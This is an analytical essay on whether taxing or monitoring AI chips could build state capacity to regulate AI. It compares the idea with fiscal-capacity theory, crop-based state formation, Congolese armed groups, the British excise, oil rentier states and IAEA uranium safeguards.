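# Can taxing or monitoring AI chips build a state's capacity to regulate AI?

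## What is regulatory capacity, and why look to AI chips for it?

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised processors called AI chips. Large data centres hold tens of thousands of them. A few companies design these chips, a single company in Taiwan makes most of them, and a few others own most of the data centres. The United States began restricting sales of the best chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it ordered companies to report large clusters of them. Measures like these are called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI system.

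Writing on compute governance mostly focuses on whether control over chips can stop someone from building dangerous AI, and less on whether it can help a government regulate AI more broadly. A government that tracks, licenses or taxes chips has to hire people, keep records, obtain legal powers and perhaps raise money. It might then be able to use these resources to regulate AI models and how people use them, or they might be useful only for overseeing chips.

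### State capacity and regulatory capacity

State capacity is a government's practical ability to collect taxes, gather information and enforce its rules. Without it, a legislature can pass an AI safety law that no official can apply. Regulatory capacity is the part of state capacity needed to oversee an industry. It has four components: information about who builds and runs what, where, and on what scale; a budget large and steady enough to pay for the work; staff with the expertise to judge what they are looking at; and the legal authority to demand records, refuse permission and impose penalties.

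A regulator needs information, expertise and legal authority, and it can lack any one of these while having the others. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that if a firm ignores a law requiring safety measures during the training of a model, the authorities can penalize it only once they learn of the breach. They also note that before the reporting order of 2023, the US government typically heard of a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) when the public did. Officials who receive a company's safety test results also need the training to understand them and the legal authority to act if the results look bad.

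Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, identify three "governance capacities" that control over compute can strengthen. Visibility is the ability to see who develops and uses advanced AI. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule. A footnote likens these to state capacity but does not develop the comparison. Visibility corresponds to information, and enforcement depends on legal authority. None of the three corresponds to money or expertise. That gap matters here because a reporting rule produces filings even if a regulator has nobody to read them.

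### From the lithography machine to the data centre

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that monitoring or controlling them covers almost all of the supply. AI chips pass through several.

Chip production depends on lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet light, and as of 2024 one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made all the machines that use it. Sastry and colleagues report that these machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a second supplier is unlikely to appear soon. They also mention analysts who think other equipment could produce high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently.

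Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. For the last quarter of 2025, Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 65.5% of the computing power shipped by the designers it covers, Google at a little over a fifth, AMD and Amazon at about 5% each, and Huawei at about 3%. The 2024 literature often put Nvidia's share above 90%, but that figure covered only graphics processors (GPUs) for data centres, which exclude the chips Google designs for itself. Google and Amazon have built their chips mainly for their own use, so a rule that applies only when a chip changes owners would miss a good part of the stock.

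Chip designers send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. Taiwan's TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMC's global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses the same data. TSMC's annual share rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). These shares cover all contract-made chips, including simple power controllers. For the advanced processes that AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%.

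To become an AI chip, a finished piece of silicon needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data fast enough to keep it busy, and a packaging step that joins memory and processor on one base. TSMC essentially controls the leading packaging method, CoWoS, and only three companies make the memory, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* identifies these two inputs and the advanced silicon itself as the main bottlenecks in production. Early estimates from the industry newsletter techsoda, in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, put SK Hynix's share of the memory for Nvidia's newest generation of chips at 60–70% and Samsung's at 20–30%.

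Packaging and memory get less attention than TSMC's factories or ASML's machines, but they may be better places to keep records of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, by value, but only about 12% of advanced silicon. Nearly everything that leaves a CoWoS line is an AI chip, while most of what leaves an advanced production line goes into phones, laptops and other products irrelevant to AI regulators. Tracking memory can also reveal activity that companies would prefer to hide. Epoch AI could not assign about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 to any of the designers it tracks, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls.

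The chain ends at the data centres. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The industry calls them hyperscalers, and most of them rent out much of their compute.

These stages lie in different countries, so which of them can serve as a chokepoint depends on the government. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, while Nvidia, Micron and the five hyperscalers are American. The United States can reach designers and owners directly, but the other stages only through allies, trade rules or pressure. Most governments have none of these firms on their soil, and can directly reach only the data centres inside their borders and the goods that pass through their customs.

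### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of compute to four properties. They rate the other ingredients of AI and the trained model on the same four properties. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
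| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large amounts of compute are detectable because they take up space and use electricity. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI processor of 2023 and 2024, draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. That was a large cluster when Sastry and colleagues made this calculation. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, roughly twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If anything, compute has become easier to detect, but Sastry and colleagues point out a limit. A satellite image can show a data centre, unless it is underground, but not what the machines inside are doing. Somebody has to ask the owner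 whether they are training a language model, answering customers or doing something unrelated to AI.

AI chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Anyone who wants to use AI chips has to possess or rent them, and two users cannot have the same processor at the same moment. Ideas are not excludable in this way. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and a published AI technique would be no easier to recall. A government's control over chips is usually indirect, however, because a private company usually holds them, and the user may be a customer on another continent.

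AI chips can be quantified in a common unit, but estimates of how many have been sold are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are theoretical peaks, and real performance can differ. Counting the chips is the bigger problem. Chipmakers do not consistently disclose their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenues, prices and analysts' reports, and in most of its 90% confidence intervals the upper bound is about twice the lower.

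Compute is easy to count, but outsiders don't have exact figures. This is probably the best modest argument for a chip registry, an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. Companies already record these numbers, so a government with the legal power to ask for them would not have to infer them from earnings calls.

The fourth property, a concentrated supply chain, still holds, though not uniformly. Fabrication and data centre ownership have both become more concentrated since 2024. Memory supply may have become slightly less so: techsoda reports that SK Hynix used to be Nvidia's almost exclusive supplier, and that Nvidia certified three suppliers for its newest memory in June 2026. The chain is still very narrow compared with those of other controlled goods. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute with authors on the 2024 paper, compares some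 steps in the compute supply chain, which have one to three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use product on the control list has between 6 and 59.

### Monitoring, licensing and taxation

Monitoring means that companies must tell the state what chips they hold or what they do with them. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required both. Companies had to report any cluster in a single data centre with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough internal connections, as well as the training of any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other proposals would have cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and report very large computing jobs. Monitoring gives a government information, but the government must add the other three parts of regulatory capacity itself. Sastry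 and colleagues also warn that a file on everybody's computing capacity would be a prime target for espionage.

Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an official permits it. Export licensing, which requires a government permit to send certain goods abroad, already applies to chips. Some researchers and companies have also proposed domestic licences for access to large amounts of compute or for particular uses of it. A licensing office necessarily has legal authority, and each application gives its staff a case file to learn from. Critics object that licences keep out new competitors and centralise power, and that licensed firms tend to capture the office that licenses them. Capture matters for capacity because an agency can have staff, files and powers and still use them on behalf of the industry.

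Taxation is the least developed of the three, and none of the twelve mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues sketch is a tax. A government could impose an excise, which is a tax on the sale, import or use of one kind of good, or it could charge regulated firms a user fee that pays for the agency regulating them. The potential tax base is large. Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia took in $89 billion from data centres in a single quarter. One per cent of that is $890 million, or about $3.6 billion over a year at the same pace. No government would collect exactly that amount, since the sales are worldwide, buyers would respond to the tax, and the figure excludes chips that Google or Amazon make for themselves. Even a fraction of it, though, would pay for many inspectors. A tax also generates records, because the authority has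 to know what it is taxing.

### The hypothesis, and where it could break

The idea is that a chokepoint makes records and revenue easy to collect. The revenue pays for staff, and the records give them something to learn from. The staff then use their skills to oversee AI models and how people use them. This last step is transfer, in which a government applies the capacity it gained by governing chips to something other than chips.

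The start of the chain looks sound for a government that can reach the right companies, because dealing with five data centre owners, or one packaging company, costs far less than dealing with thousands of firms that build AI products. The later steps depend on politics. Revenue from a chip tax goes into the general budget unless a law earmarks it (reserves it for a stated purpose), so a legislature can collect billions from chips and give its AI regulator nothing. Similarly, records turn into expertise only if somebody qualified has time to study them.

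Transfer is the step with the least support because, as the last column of the table shows, a trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability, the qualities that make chips convenient. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, and that anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can copy them at will. Some risky systems don't need much compute even for training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level after training with fewer than 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took.

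A regulator also learns less about frontier developers from knowing where the chips are than one might expect. Epoch AI argues that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. It puts OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while the world total in The Decoder's report had passed 15 million, so one of the largest developers used roughly a tenth. Developers also often rent their compute, so a registry of chip owners would not show how much each developer uses. To work that out for five leading developers, Epoch AI had to piece together power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' estimates.

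The case that taxing or monitoring chips helps a state learn to regulate AI is stronger than these difficulties suggest. Training compute is a rough guide to what a general-purpose model can do, so a regulator with compute records knows which models to examine first. If a model causes harm, a regulator that already works with the cloud companies could get it shut down quickly and find out who was running it. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta both own chips and build models, so an agency that has learned to handle Google's confidential data, or to defend a rule against Google in court, would not have to learn this again to regulate models. The agency would still lack people who can test a model for dangerous abilities, because auditing chip shipments does not teach that skill.

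There are two separate claims here. The modest one is that governments can control chips. The supply chain makes this plausible, and governments have at least attempted it through export controls. Sastry and colleagues defend a version of this claim, with many cautions, and Heim and colleagues tell readers that suspicion of a paper with several OpenAI employees among its authors "is healthy". The ambitious claim is that controlling chips builds capacity that governments can then use to regulate models and their uses. A sceptic could accept every market share given above and still reject this second claim, because concentration shows that a government could get hold of the chips, but not that doing so would build that capacity. Evidence for the ambitious claim would have to come from the history of an agency that began with a narrow, countable good, grew in money and skill because of it, and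 then used the same people to oversee something harder to count.

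## When has an easily taxed resource strengthened a state, and when has it weakened one?

A government has to pay for tax inspectors, registers and appeal courts before they bring in any revenue, and it may have lost power by then. *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) therefore treats the power to tax as an investment. It defines fiscal capacity as the largest share of people's income that a government can tax, given that people can earn the rest informally, out of the collector's sight. A government can set any tax rate up to that limit, but only earlier spending on administration can raise the limit.

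### Why a bigger tax base can justify a bigger tax office

In Besley and Persson's model a government invests in one period and collects in the next, but a one-period version with invented numbers is enough to show the reasoning. Let *Y* be the income that the government would like to tax, and *t* the share of it that the tax office can reach. Let *v* be the benefit of a dollar of revenue relative to a dollar spent on the tax office. An office able to reach a share *t* costs ½*ct*², where *c* measures how hard the income is to observe. Squaring *t* makes each further step more expensive than the last, because the first taxpayers are easy to find and the last ones are hiding. The government chooses *t* to get the largest possible value of

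*vtY* − ½*ct*²

Raising *t* slightly brings in *vY* and costs *ct* per unit of increase. The government raises *t* until these are equal, at *t* = *vY*/*c*, or until *t* reaches 100%, whichever comes first. Here are five cases, with money in millions of dollars.

| Case | *Y* | *v* | *c* | Share reached | Revenue | Cost of tax office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small base | 100 | 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 | 5 |
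| Base doubles | 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
| Base doubles, revenue worth half as much | 200 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 10% | 20 | 5 |
| Small base, easier to observe | 100 | 1 | 500 | 20% | 20 | 10 |
| Small base, almost impossible to hide | 100 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 100 | 1 |

Doubling the income quadruples what the government should spend on its tax office, from 5 to 20. Similarly, in Besley and Persson's model, the return to a slightly stronger tax office equals national income multiplied by the net value of public money, so they expect richer countries to build stronger tax systems.

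The third row concerns politics. Revenue is worth less to a government if its citizens share few needs that public money could meet, or if ministers expect rivals to take over the tax office and use it against them. Besley and Persson find that political stability and strong demand for shared public goods both raise investment in state capacity. War is their standard example of such demand. Britain introduced an income tax in its 1798 budget to help pay for war with France, and during its Civil War the United States founded the agency that became the Internal Revenue Service.

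They support the model with correlations between countries, which they call preliminary. The model also uses a whole country's income as the tax base. An office that can tax everybody's income has to know something about everybody, so their result doesn't imply that taxing one valuable commodity would have the same effect.

The last two rows go beyond Besley and Persson, and they matter more for chips. If income becomes somewhat easier to observe, each inspector brings in more, so a larger office is worth paying for. But if income becomes almost impossible to hide, a few clerks can collect all of it. Between the fourth row and the fifth, revenue rises from 20 to 100 while spending on the office falls from 10 to 1. An easily taxed resource can therefore give a government a lot of money and hardly any reason to build an administration.

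### What a collector can see

*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the rise of the first states depended on the kind of crop farmers grew, not the size of the harvest. The traditional account instead credits the surplus that farming produced, which fed rulers and soldiers. Cereals ripen in one season and farmers have to store them to eat through the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and can take grain to the capital without it spoiling. Cassava, a root crop, can stay in the ground until someone wants it and rots soon after harvest, so a distant ruler can take little of it, even if its farmers eat as well as wheat farmers.

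Their main test uses the Ethnographic Atlas, George Murdock's database of pre-industrial societies, which ranks each society on a five-level scale from no authority above the local community to a large state. Among 952 societies, those living mainly on cereals average 0.70 levels higher than the rest. But the causation could run the other way, since rulers might have pushed their subjects into growing grain. The three economists therefore predict each society's crop from how many more calories cereals would yield than roots in its climate. On this estimate, growing cereals raises a society by just over one level, about the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom, and fertile land has no detectable effect of its own.

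Their direct evidence on taxation is more limited, since only 56 societies have data on the tax burden. Cereals raise it by about one point on a scale from 0 to 2, but Mayshar and colleagues advise caution about this result. Their data on 159 territories over the last thousand years provide more support. When crops crossed the Atlantic after 1492, states grew more complex where the new plants gave cereals a larger advantage over roots. Higher yields alone made no difference.

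In a replication, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main results from the atlas and then varied the method. When they capped the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the estimated effect halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect also lost statistical significance when they compared only cereal growers with root growers, and this comparison suggested that heavier reliance on either kind of farming goes with more hierarchy. They did not retest the other datasets. The theory remains plausible, but the estimate of one level on the scale is fragile. None of these tests can isolate the effect of taxation, because storable grain also encourages trade and communal granaries, which might both require leaders.

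Eastern Congo can be studied more closely, because people who lived there when the value of two minerals jumped could describe the consequences. The central government has lost direct control of large areas, and armed groups and army units illegally tax mines and villages. For *On the Origins of the State* (2018), Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages, where they spent a week interviewing households and local history specialists. He used these accounts to reconstruct what armed groups did each year from 1995 at the villages and at 411 mining sites.

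Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, porters carry it out in sacks, and planes take it away. When Sony announced a new PlayStation in 2000, speculators drove coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram, and it crashed around Christmas. The price of gold rose after 2006 to as much as six times its earlier level. A gold miner finds between one and ten grams a day, which he can hide or swallow.

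When the price of coltan rose, the armed groups settled at the mines, blocked the roads to tax the sacks of coltan, and offered protection. The political economist Mancur Olson called such groups "stationary bandits", robbers who have a reason to keep their victims productive because they stay in one place. A doubling of the US coltan price raised an index of control, taxation and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, mostly near airstrips. When the price of gold rose, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent the earnings. A doubling of the gold price raised a similar index there by 0.33 standard deviations.

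Sánchez de la Sierra uses US prices because the groups could affect local prices. People remember events from ten or fifteen years earlier imperfectly, but it is hard to see why their errors would lead them to report coltan taxes at the mines and gold taxes in the villages.

### A tax that takes work

To tax coltan, the groups needed a roadblock at the mine and somebody to inspect the sacks. To raise revenue from gold mining, they had to tax people, through permits to work in the mines and charges on selling food in the village market. As the gold price rose, groups became more likely to run a fiscal administration in the villages they controlled.

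One armed group, the Nduma Defense of Congo-Renouvelé, shows how much work this can involve. In 2017 it taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It collected a monthly poll tax by running a census in each village, auditing payments and issuing tax tokens. It also charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

The opposite happened in villages near coltan mines. As the coltan price rose, armed groups dismantled the fiscal and judicial administrations they had been running there. Sánchez de la Sierra calls this an administration "resource curse" and attributes it to opportunity cost, because the groups could earn more from the same effort at the mine, where taxes were easier to collect, than in the villages. This case is close to the last row of the table, and it is evidence against expecting a conspicuous, valuable good to build an administration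 by itself.

Eighteenth-century Britain, a functioning state, also had an easy tax and a hard one. Customs officers could wait for imports at the ports. The excise fell on goods made inside the country, such as beer, malt, candles, soap and leather, so its officers had to find thousands of producers and measure what they made. John Brewer's *The Sinews of Power* (1989), a history of the English state from 1688 to 1783, describes how this work shaped the excise service. Recruits learned arithmetic and how to gauge the contents of a barrel, and had to pass an examination. Officers followed set rounds and wrote down every measurement, and supervisors measured again to check. The commissioners moved officers between districts to keep them from growing too friendly with local brewers. In the customs service, meanwhile, ministers still gave out many posts as favours.

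Brewer counts about 1,200 excise officers in 1690 and nearly 5,000 in the early 1780s. The tax alone cannot explain this growth. Britain was at war for much of the period and needed the money, so *v* was high in Besley and Persson's terms. The excise was also unpopular, and in 1733 opposition forced Robert Walpole to abandon his plan to extend it to wine and tobacco.

The excise officers' skills later helped regulate the country's food, which comes close to the kind of case that would support the ambitious claim about chips. In 1842 the excise set up a laboratory to catch manufacturers who bulked out tobacco with cheaper substances. In 1875 Parliament passed the Sale of Food and Drugs Act, which made the same laboratory, by then part of the Inland Revenue, the referee in disputes over adulterated food. The local analysts whose findings it reviewed often challenged its competence, particularly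 on milk.

The chemists' expertise transferred from tobacco to food for reasons that may not apply to chips. Finding foreign matter in tobacco and finding it in food take similar skills, whereas counting chips and testing AI models do not. The chemists also got the new role only because Parliament passed a law giving it to them.

### Money that takes no work

Oil is the standard example of an easily taxed resource that weakens a state. Much of its price is economic rent, meaning income above what it costs to keep the resource in use, and a government can collect its share from a few companies at a few terminals. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on such income a rentier state. According to the rentier-state argument, a government that must tax its citizens has to count them, bargain with them and give them something in return, whereas a government with oil can avoid this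 and buy support with public jobs and low taxes.

Terry Lynn Karl's *The Paradox of Plenty* (1997) examines how oil revenue shaped the state in Venezuela and compares Venezuela with other oil exporters, including Iran, Nigeria, Algeria and Indonesia. Oil money reached these governments while their institutions were still weak, and officials learned to hand it out rather than to collect taxes or plan. The price booms of the 1970s then made their states larger without making them much more capable. Karl contrasts these countries with Norway, which had a professional civil service and an established democracy before it found oil, and used those institutions to manage the new industry.

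In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for growing dependence on resources to make a country more authoritarian. Ross replied in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that the harm mostly occurred from the 1970s onwards, after governments had nationalised their oil industries and begun to keep far more of the money.

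Scholars still disagree about when resource revenue weakens a state. Ross argues that oil in the ground does little harm by itself, and that the effect depends on how much of the income reaches the government. Karl adds, from a comparison with Norway, that the kind of government receiving the income also matters. Neither view supports the claim that resource revenue always ruins states.

Comparing local governments within one country avoids some of these difficulties, because they all work under the same constitution. Lucie Gadenne's *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?* (2017) studies municipalities in Brazil. Some joined a programme that helped them modernise their tax administration, and they used the extra tax revenue to provide more and better school facilities. Others received larger federal transfers because their population had passed a threshold in the transfer formula. Gadenne found no improvement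 in school facilities from these transfers, although municipalities were as free to spend them on schools as they were to spend tax revenue.

In *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (2023), Luis Martínez similarly compares Colombian municipalities' property tax revenue, which rose when land valuations were updated, with their oil royalties, which rose with the world oil price. Tax revenue did more for local education, health and water services than an equal amount of royalties. Oil windfalls also made it more likely that the authorities would punish mayors and other senior officials for misconduct.

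The usual reading, which may well be right, is that citizens watch their own money more closely than money from elsewhere. Collecting a tax also forces officials to find out about the people and property they are taxing. The political scientist James C. Scott called the result legibility. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, quotes Scott's description of the premodern state as "in many crucial respects, partially blind", with no detailed map of its land or people and no common measure for comparing them.

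A Brazilian municipality that modernises its tax administration gets better records as well as more money. In Colombia, too, the municipalities with higher tax revenue had up-to-date land registers. Transfers and royalties bring money without such records, so part of the benefit that Gadenne and Martínez attribute to taxation could come from the better records. Their studies show that the source of revenue matters, but not how much of the difference is due to taxation itself and how much to the records.

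A government could collect information about chips without raising revenue by creating a registry with no tax attached. It could also raise revenue while learning very little by taxing the output of a single packaging company, which would only have to report how many units it had packaged. Registries have a limit that Scott also described, which is that officials must ignore most other things to measure one thing well. An agency with excellent counts of chips could easily come to treat the counts as a picture of AI.

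### Living on revenue from AI

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the rentier-state argument to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments and companies pay for schools, hospitals and roads partly because they profit from a healthy and skilled workforce. If AI systems did most work more cheaply than people, governments and companies would no longer depend on the population for their income and would lose this reason to invest in it. Citizens would also lose bargaining power, because employers would no longer need the workers who went on strike.

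Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes taxing the tokens (units of text or other data) that AI models process for customers, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how a shrinking role for labour would affect public revenue. If α is the share of national income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much the taxable base shrinks in response to tax, the most that a government can raise from labour as a share of the economy is

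(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the ceiling is about 46% of the economy when capital takes 40% of income, and under 10% when capital takes 90%. In the second case, a government would have to tax consumption or capital, and Irwin and colleagues fear that a state that relied on taxes from AI capital would stop caring for its people. They want legislatures to pass such taxes before the incentive to do so disappears.

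They illustrate the danger with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. That poorly describes Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public jobs, schools and health care. It also misses the rentier-state prediction that citizens receive benefits as gifts and have little power to demand them.

Better evidence for the mechanism comes from Congo. *On the Ends of the State*, by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, studies villages that armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting in 2009. An international military operation then permanently ended the groups' ability to tax these villages, and the same groups began taking the villagers' property by force. They had protected the villagers only as long as they expected to profit from them in future.

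The strongest reply is that elected governments need votes, and each vote counts the same however much tax the voter pays. Pensioners in rich democracies pay less tax than workers and cost the state more, yet politicians court them. Norway shows that a state can collect large rents and stay accountable if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. Even in Congo, Sánchez de la Sierra found that household welfare was higher under local militias (by 0.24 standard deviations) and army units (by 0.32), but no higher under groups from outside. All of them lived on illegal taxes, so their other motives must have mattered too.

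This reply is convincing for a democracy that taxes AI while most people still work. It is weaker if AI takes over most work. Every government needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and police officers, whom oil never replaced but AI might. Elections matter only while the people who carry out orders respect the results. Norway's government has always depended on such people, so we don't know whether its institutions would survive if it stopped needing them. The intelligence curse is therefore a serious concern for a future in which AI does most work, but a bad reason to oppose taxing chips now. A 1% charge on Nvidia's current data-centre sales would raise the equivalent of less than 0.1% of US federal revenue, which is too little to turn any government into a rentier state.

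### What carries over to a modern democracy

The findings on how states begin depend on the state being weak or absent. Grain may have helped the first rulers to tax, and coltan led armed groups to police a mine, but in both cases nobody else was already doing so. The United States or a European country already has courts and a tax office, and a chip tax would add one more return to the many that office handles. Unlike the coltan groups, its officials also couldn't drop their other duties to pursue the new revenue. Sánchez de la Sierra expects established bureaucracies to change more slowly.

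The incentive to collect taxes as cheaply as possible carries over to chips. A finance ministry that wanted revenue from them would look for the fewest taxpayers and the simplest measure, so it would probably tax the importer, the designer or the packaging plant. This would be good tax policy, but the government would learn almost nothing about AI from it. The British excise trained its officers because the work was difficult. To get a similar effect from chips, a legislature would have to ask for more information than the tax requires, such as who uses the chips and for what kind of work. It would also have to accept a higher cost of collection and give the job to people who could learn from the answers.

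The Brazilian and Colombian results are more relevant than the Congolese ones because they come from elected governments, but the mechanism may not apply to a chip tax. A homeowner notices a property tax bill and can ask the mayor where the money went. Most voters would notice a chip tax, if at all, as a slightly higher price for a software subscription. A handful of very large companies would pay the tax directly and have the strongest reason to watch how the government spent the money. They might insist on competent inspectors or prefer ones who leave them alone.

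Norway's advantage also may not fully carry over to AI. Rich democracies generally have strong institutions, but few have an experienced AI regulator, and chip revenue would arrive while their AI regulators were still new. Even a country with an excellent civil service can give a large budget to an agency that doesn't yet know how to use it.

Modern law also limits what one government office may do with another's records. US law makes tax returns confidential, with exceptions for listed agencies and purposes. If the Internal Revenue Service collected a chip tax, Congress would probably have to add an exception before an AI regulator could see the returns, or give the regulator its own power to demand the information.

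## What did regulating uranium, ozone-depleting chemicals and offshore oil teach?

Public agencies have already monitored valuable, countable goods in three industries, as they might monitor chips. International inspectors count uranium but collect no money from it. The United States rationed and taxed the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Until an offshore oil rig exploded in 2010, a single US agency also collected the revenue from offshore oil and policed the safety of the rigs. These cases are a closer guide to chips than grain or coltan are, because the governments involved already had courts, tax offices and trained officials.

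### Uranium

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and raising that to weapons grade takes a plant full of specialised machines. The material is radioactive, so instruments can identify it and measure how enriched it is. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

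The inspections rely on material accountancy, which works much like a bank audit. A country first reports all its nuclear material. Each plant then records what it receives, ships and loses, and the country passes these figures on. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the country's reports, count and weigh containers and take samples. They leave seals and cameras behind so that they don't have to measure everything again next time. At the end of each period they calculate

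material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium-235, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. It should have 510 kg left. If the inspectors find 502 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, and they have to decide whether somebody took it or the measurements were slightly off.

The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would need. It aims to detect the loss of that much within a month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA 2025). To have a 95% chance of noticing that 25 kg is missing, with a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors need the standard deviation of their measurement error to be below about 7.6 kg (25/3.3). If that error is 1% of the material handled, a plant can process only about 760 kg between full measurements before the error could hide a 25 kg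 loss. This work therefore taught the agency a good deal of chemistry and statistics.

The IAEA does these checks, which it calls safeguards, on a small budget. They have recently cost roughly €150 million a year, about a twentieth of what a 1% charge on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise. Member governments pay, and from the mid-1980s until 2003 they held the agency's budget roughly flat in real terms while the amount of material to check kept growing. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, and the head of the safeguards department expected the workload to keep rising.

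### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. The accounts those inspectors checked were accurate for the uranium Iraq had declared but did not cover the rest.

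The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by confirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. It also asked countries to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of about six months before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each country can choose to accept. Those that accept it must also declare their uranium mines, enrichment research and production of centrifuge parts. Inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site in these countries at short notice and wipe surfaces for particles of enriched uranium, which can reveal work that ended years before.

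Many countries still haven't accepted these powers, and the agency's findings vary accordingly. At the end of 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of these, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about the declared material. It drew no conclusion for another 15 countries. They have old agreements for countries with little nuclear material, which the IAEA explains suspend both the initial report and the agency's right to check.

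Iran shows how long questions about an undeclared programme can stay unresolved, even with the new methods. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. It couldn't establish whether the material used there was still outside safeguards. Military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites later that month interrupted the ordinary accounting of Iran's nuclear material. On 30 July the agency told Iran that a check of its highly enriched uranium was overdue, and in November it was still waiting for a report on the damaged facilities (IAEA 2025).

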